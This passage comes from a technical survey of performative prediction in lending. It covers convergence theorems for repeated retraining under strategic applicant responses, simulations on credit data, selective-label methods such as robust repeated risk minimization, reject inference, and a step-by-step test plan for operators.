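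Mofakhami and colleagues therefore impose a stricter condition on the data so that they can relax the one on the loss. Their theorem covers neural networks when users respond by redrawing their features at random, while the theorem from Perdomo and colleagues covers simpler models when users may choose their best response, provided it changes smoothly with the model. Neither theorem covers a neural network with a strict cut-off and applicants who change their features just enough to pass it.

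### Tighter bounds and older data

Khorsandi and colleagues improve the prediction-based theorem by measuring the distance between models on the induced data instead of the base distribution. This removes C, so the factor becomes √ε · M/γ, with ε redefined to match. For RIR, the new ε grows no faster than δ^(−3/2) as δ falls, compared with δ^(−2) for the earlier result restated in the same terms. They give the growth rate without the constant, so we can't calculate a new minimum for δ to replace 0.5. The result also applies only to convex classes of models.

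They then prove that no better general factor is possible for RRM under either their conditions or the 2020 conditions. The example for the 2020 conditions is a population whose average response is ε times the parameter, with a loss that makes each retraining multiply the parameter by exactly εβ/γ. Any faster guarantee would need further assumptions or a different way of retraining.

RRM trains only on data from the latest round, whereas the methods that Khorsandi and colleagues call *affine risk minimizers* train on a weighted mixture of data from several rounds, with weights that add up to 1. This doesn't change which models are stable, because if the same model has been deployed in every round of the mixture, the mixture is that model's induced distribution.

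In their main result of this kind, they state that an equal mixture of the last two rounds converges if √ε · M/γ is below 2/√3, or about 1.155, compared with 1 for ordinary RRM. The conditions include a convex class and a version of the sensitivity limit, ε/C, that holds on the base distribution. The comparison with RRM is exact only when C is close to 1, meaning that deployment hardly changes how common each combination of features is. For RIR with redrawn labels, the higher threshold would lower the minimum δ for a convex class from 0.5 to about 0.46.

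#### When averaging helps

A simple example shows why older data can help, and also raises a doubt about the theorem. Suppose each retraining on the latest data multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by 1.1. If the model *overshoots*, the distance also changes sign each time. If the response is *self-reinforcing*, the sign stays the same. This table is original analysis and gives the distance after each retraining:

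| Response and training data | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting, latest round | 1 | −1.10 | 1.21 | −1.33 | 1.46 |
| Overshooting, last two rounds | 1 | −1.10 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.35 |
| Self-reinforcing, latest round | 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Self-reinforcing, last two rounds | 1 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.32 |

When the model overshoots, one round of data is too high and the next too low, so their average is close to the stable value. Averaging slows the drift but doesn't reverse it when the response is self-reinforcing, because the two rounds are then both too high or both too low.

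The self-reinforcing pattern can occur in problems that meet the published conditions. Suppose a model makes a single prediction between −0.02 and 0.02, each outcome is −1 or 1, and the average outcome is 1.1 times the prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, C is 1 and √ε · M/γ is about 1.12, below the threshold of 1.155. Averaged retraining still moves the prediction away from zero in growing steps until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. Khorsandi and colleagues' proof, however, relies on the steps shrinking.

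The edge counts as a stable point here, so this case contradicts only the claim that the steps shrink. A version with two groups also contradicts the claim of convergence. If a higher prediction for group A slightly raises group B's outcomes, and a higher prediction for B slightly lowers A's, averaged retraining can circle the stable point forever. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, such as a limit on self-reinforcing responses. An operator whose predictions alternate between too high and too low has good reason to train on the last two rounds, but the threshold of 1.155 offers no reassurance if the predictions keep drifting in one direction.

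Khorsandi and colleagues also prove limits on what any such mixture can achieve. Under the 2020 conditions, for some problems, no choice of weights reduces the factor per round below half of εβ/γ. Under the prediction-based conditions, the corresponding limit is about 0.42 times √ε · M/γ. In the worst cases, older data can't make up for a very strong response, so the operator has to weaken the response, for example by verifying the features that people find easiest to change.

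## Testing the retrained model on simulated and live data

The convergence theorems cover only some combinations of model and response, so researchers have also simulated the retraining loop. Three of the studies already described use the *Give Me Some Credit* records. In each, the borrowers are real, their responses are simulated, and the simulated bank learns whether every applicant defaults. A real lender learns this only about the applicants it accepts, so a test on live data needs extra steps.

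### Random redraws with real borrowers

Mofakhami and colleagues gave their simulated bank 11 features for each borrower and a label for whether the borrower had defaulted. The bank's model was a two-layer neural network with six hidden units. In each round, as described earlier, the bank rejected applicants with probability f(x) + δ, and those it rejected kept their labels but took their strategic features from other borrowers. The bank then trained the network on the new records until the average loss changed by less than a billionth between training steps.

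They ran this with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For neural networks, the corrected theorem guarantees that retraining gets close to a stable model if δ is above about 0.67. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, including with larger networks of 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theorem doesn't cover 0.1 and 0.4, so no result at those values could have contradicted it.

Retraining converged at δ = 0.7, although neither bound guarantees convergence there. The published threshold assumes that labels are redrawn, but the simulation keeps them. Under the looser bound for kept labels, the threshold for networks is at least 0.74, a minimum reached when exactly half the people in every group with the same non-strategic features default. This suggests that the bounds are cautious, as they were in the applicant example.

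The loss figures for different values of δ are not comparable. The bank records a default as 1 − δ, so its labels are 0 and 0.1 when δ is 0.9, but 0 and 0.9 when δ is 0.1. The maximum squared error is 81 times as large in the second case. A lower loss at δ = 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the bank predicts defaults better.

### Best responses with the same data

Perdomo and colleagues used a subset of the data in which half the borrowers had defaulted, far more than a normal lender would see. Their bank used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

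| | Mofakhami and colleagues | Perdomo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Neural network | Logistic regression |
| Who changes features | Rejected applicants | All applicants |
| New values | Another borrower's | Old values minus ε times the weights |
| True label | Kept | Kept |
| Stronger response | Lower δ | Higher ε |
| Theory guarantees convergence | δ above about 0.67, if labels are redrawn | ε below γ/β |
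| Result | Converges at δ = 0.7 and 0.9 | Converges in a few rounds for small ε, diverges for large ε |

Perdomo and colleagues also tried a less computationally intensive routine that makes one small adjustment to the model per round instead of refitting it fully. It converged for small ε as well, but more slowly.

Both studies found that retraining converges when the response is weak. We can't tell from them whether random redraws or best responses are easier for a bank to handle, because the models differ and δ and ε have no common scale. A fair comparison would use the same model for both and match the strength of the responses, for instance by how much each one raises the first model's loss.

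### Which features the stable model relies on

Mofakhami and colleagues write that the stable classifier "relies less on non-strategic features". They probably meant "strategic features", because their next sentences give the argument described earlier, that the network learns to rely less on those features, and that argument fits the mechanism.

They present the explanation as an intuition, but a researcher could test it by shuffling the strategic features among applicants in the base data and measuring how much the model's loss rises. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants and kept labels, shuffling the number of credit lines raises the average squared error by 0.020 for the original model and by 0.006 for the stable one. If the rise did not also shrink from the original model to the stable one in the real simulation, the explanation would be wrong.

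### Training on several rounds of data

Khorsandi and colleagues repeated the resample-if-rejected simulation to test whether older data help. They trained each new model on an equal mixture of data from the last one, two or four rounds, the most recent half of all rounds, or every round so far, and averaged the results over 500 runs of each method.

They measure the *loss shift*, the absolute difference between a model's loss just before people respond to it and just after. The model stays the same, so only the data can cause the difference. In the applicant example, the loss shift is 0.014 for the original model and about 0.00003 after one retraining.

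Training on two rounds instead of one cut the loss shift nearly in half. The benefit was greatest in the early rounds, but some of it remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows reduced the shift further, but by less each time, and training on half the rounds gave almost the same result as training on all of them. Computing time and memory grow in proportion to the number of rounds used, so two rounds may be the best compromise for an operator.

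Part of the improvement may have come from having more data. Each round swaps features at random, and a model trained on two rounds has twice as many records to average out the chance variation. Giving the one-round method twice as many records per round would separate this effect from the benefit of using older data.

A small loss shift also doesn't make a model useful. In the applicant example, a bank that predicts a 20% risk for everyone has a loss shift of exactly zero, because its predictions ignore the features that people change. An operator needs to look at the loss itself as well as the shift.

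### What a simulated response leaves open

Convergence in these simulations shows only that retraining works for the behaviour the researchers programmed in. Simulations are still useful for finding programming errors and comparing retraining methods before anyone's loan depends on them.

The two studies with random redraws also assume that strategic and non-strategic features are independent. An operator can check this before running a simulation by training a model to predict the strategic features from the others. If the model does better than guessing the average, the assumption fails, and the simulation should copy features from similar applicants instead.

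Checking how users respond to the classifier requires deploying it. In the applicant example, the resample-if-rejected model predicts that 4,500 of 10,000 records will have many credit lines after deployment. If the model is right, the real count will usually be within about 100 of this. If the bank counts 3,800, applicants are probably choosing to have fewer lines instead of ending up with a random number, as in the model.

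### Outcomes that a lender never sees

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* adds to the retraining loop the restriction that a lender can observe defaults only among people who received loans. The lender deploys a model, the population responds, and the lender sees every applicant's features. It accepts those whose score reaches a threshold and later learns whether they repaid.

The simplest response is to retrain on the accepted applicants alone. The paper gives an example in which this goes badly even if no applicant changes their features in response to the model. Put in terms of loans, suppose 900 renters and 100 homeowners apply, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has only one weight, θ, which can range from 0 to 5. A higher weight raises the predicted chance that owners will repay and lowers the predicted chance for renters by the same amount. The bank accepts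 anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that an owner repays | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted chance that a renter repays | 50% | 0.7% |
| Applicants the bank accepts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average loss on owners | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Average loss on all applicants | 0.69 | 4.5 |

If the bank could see every outcome, retraining would give a weight of 0, which is the stable model. But if it starts with any weight above 0, it rejects all the renters and sees outcomes only for owners, who all repay. Retraining on those records moves the weight straight to 5, as far from the stable model as the range allows. The bank's records then show every loan repaid, while it keeps rejecting 900 good customers.

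The error is this large because the model can't raise its prediction for owners without lowering it for renters. A more flexible model could predict correctly for owners but would have no evidence about renters. The example proves that the error can be this large, but it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

### Planning for the worst case

The paper's remedy, *robust repeated risk minimization*, uses the features of rejected applicants and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each one's chance of repaying. The lender trains on real outcomes for accepted applicants. For a rejected applicant, it trains as though her chance of repaying were a weighted average of l and u, with more weight on whichever limit gives the model a higher loss. If the lender knows nothing and uses limits of 0% and 100%, this pulls her predicted chance towards 50%.

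The lender can get better limits on a rejected applicant's chance of repaying by looking at similar people it has accepted at any time. Suppose the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted people at a distance of 0.2 repay 55% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance must be between 52% and 58%. These limits can become tighter as successive models accept different kinds of people. The calculation is valid only if the maximum rate of change is correct, and the lender can't learn that rate from accepted applicants alone.

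For logistic regression, the paper proves that one round of robust retraining gives a model whose distance from the one trained on every outcome is at most

(R/γ) · E[ (1 − O)(u − l) ]

Here R is the largest size of any applicant's feature vector, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and the limits for those applicants are 8 percentage points apart on average, the expectation is 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. Rejecting fewer people or narrowing the gap between the limits therefore tightens the guarantee.

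Over many rounds, the model's distance from the stable model ends up no greater than κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest gap that one round can create. The value η, which must be below 1, is the ratio εβ/γ from the 2020 convergence condition. The bound is 2κ when η is 0.5 and 10κ when η is 0.9. The paper doesn't prove that the method converges, so the model may keep moving within this distance.

The guarantee also requires the population's response to change gradually with the model. The paper acknowledges that a strict threshold can break this condition, because a tiny change in the model can reverse decisions. The guarantee may therefore fail when people respond to a rejection, which is the case of most interest here.

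#### The lending experiment

The paper tests the method on simulated applicants based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants per round for 400 rounds. An applicant's credit score rises if they are more likely than not to repay and falls otherwise, and it changes more when the model predicts a higher chance of repayment. Applicants do not game the model. The training objective also penalizes giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

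By the end, the average limits for rejected applicants were 16% and 24%. Robust retraining came closer to the stable model than any other method without full access to the outcomes, and its loss nearly matched that of a bank that could see every outcome. Training on a mixture of the last three rounds, as in Khorsandi and colleagues' method, did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants, because older data don't help if the same kinds of people are missing from every round.

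These results assume that the bank knows how quickly the chance of repaying can change with the features. The true value was 0.15. The paper also tried wrong values, including an estimate from 2,000 applicants accepted regardless of their scores:

| Rate used | Distance from the stable model | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
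| 0.287 (estimated) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

The distance more than doubled from the first row to the last, but the loss hardly changed, so in this case a bank would gain little by getting closer to the stable model. The value of 0.075 gave the best result, but a bank shouldn't choose a low value for that reason, since limits that are too tight can exclude the true chance of repaying and void the guarantee.

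### Reject inference

Lenders faced this problem long before research on performative prediction. Credit scorers use the term *reject inference* for methods of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. Common ones include:

| Method | What the lender does | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Fits a model to accepted borrowers and uses its predictions as labels for rejected applicants | Rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same recorded features |
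| Reweighting | Gives accepted borrowers more weight if applicants like them had a low chance of acceptance | Some applicants had no chance at all, as under a strict cut-off |
| Parcelling | Assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, by a chosen factor such as 1.5 | The factor is wrong |
| Outside records | Looks up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders | The other lenders also chose whom to accept, or lent on different terms |

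Only the outside records contain new outcomes. Extrapolation labels rejected applicants using a model trained without data on whether such applicants repaid or defaulted. Its results can still look convincing because the dataset is complete.

The problem with reweighting also appeared in the lending experiment. One method tested there, a *doubly robust estimator*, combines a model of the outcome with weights based on the chance of acceptance. It diverged, probably because the strict threshold gave many applicants no chance of acceptance.

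#### What resubmissions reveal about rejected applicants

Linked resubmissions can supply some of the missing outcomes, as the following original analysis shows. In the earlier score example, applicants are qualified if their original score is at least 60. Suppose qualified applicants always repay and the others always default. The bank has 10,000 applicants and a cut-off of 70, and rejected applicants can redraw their score once.

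| First score | Applicants | Accepted at either attempt | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 60 to 70 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| 70 or above | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

If the bank keeps only the final scores, it sees 5,100 borrowers with scores of 70 or more, of whom 35% defaulted. The default rate is the same at every score, so the score looks useless. If the bank has also kept the first scores, it can see that the 300 borrowers who started between 60 and 70 all repaid. It learns that its cut-off for first attempts is 10 points too high, without having accepted anyone below the cut-off on purpose.

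This works because the applicants' labels stay the same and chance alone determines who passes the second time. If more careful borrowers are also better at improving their applications, the accepted resubmissions will make rejected applicants look safer than they are. People who never reapply remain unobserved, as do the first scores of people who changed their features before applying.

### A test plan

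1. Give each case an identifier that stays the same when the user resubmits. For every attempt, store the time, the features, the prediction, the decision and the version of the model.

2. Never overwrite a first submission. Hold back a random part of each round's records from training, because a model's loss on its own training data is usually too low.

3. Before deployment, simulate several plausible responses and write down what each implies for the features and the default rate. Otherwise it is easy to find an explanation for any result afterwards.

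4. Accept a small random sample of the cases that the model would reject, if a mistake would do limited harm. Suppose a bank rejects 4,000 applicants and lends to 200 of them at random. If 60 default, the rate for the whole group is probably between 24% and 36%. Halving this range would take 800 loans and about 240 defaults. When the bank calculates its overall loss, each of the 200 should count 20 times, since they stand for 4,000 people.

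The bank could limit the damage by making the loans small, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. It shouldn't run this test with loans that could lead a borrower to lose her home. A platform can have reviewers label a random sample of blocked posts, so it doesn't need to publish anything harmful.

5. Deploy the new model for a random half of users and keep the old one for the rest. A recession would affect both halves, whereas people who respond to their own rejections would respond to whichever model rejected them. If users in one half hear about the other half's model, the comparison will underestimate the response.

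6. Compare the new model's loss before and after people respond to it. The selective-labels paper calls this difference the *performative gap*:

   loss of the new model on the data it induces − loss of the new model on the data induced by the old model

This is the loss shift without the absolute value, so its sign also shows whether the response made the model better or worse. Both losses should include the random sample of rejected cases.

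7. Retrain and repeat the comparison. The gap should shrink from one deployment to the next.

The test needs enough records to distinguish a real change in error from chance. In the applicant example, the original model's squared error rises by 0.014 when people respond to it. With 10,000 records before and 10,000 after, the standard error of that difference (how much it varies by chance) is about 0.003, so the rise is clear. With 1,000 records each time, the standard error is about 0.01, and the same rise could easily be chance.

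Each kind of failure leaves a different pattern in the results:

| What the operator sees | Probable failure |
|---|---|
| The loss jumps after every deployment, and the jumps don't shrink | Retraining isn't converging |
| The loss rises just as much for users who still have the old model | Something other than the new model changed the data |
| The gap is near zero, but the model predicts no better than the overall average | The model is stable, but its features have lost their signal |
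| The loss is low for accepted cases and high for the random sample | The model is wrong about people it rejects |
| The new features don't match any of the simulations | The assumed response is wrong |
| The features match, but resubmissions default more often than predicted | The changes didn't reduce risk as much as the operator assumed |
| First submissions change as much as resubmissions | People are anticipating the decision |

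In the example with renters and owners, the bank's loss is 0.007 on the people it accepts but would be about 5 on a random sample of renters. The bank would not discover this by retraining on accepted applicants, however many times it did so.

If applicants' features already differ from those in the simulations, a lender should correct its model of how applicants respond before retraining, without waiting to confirm the problem from defaults.
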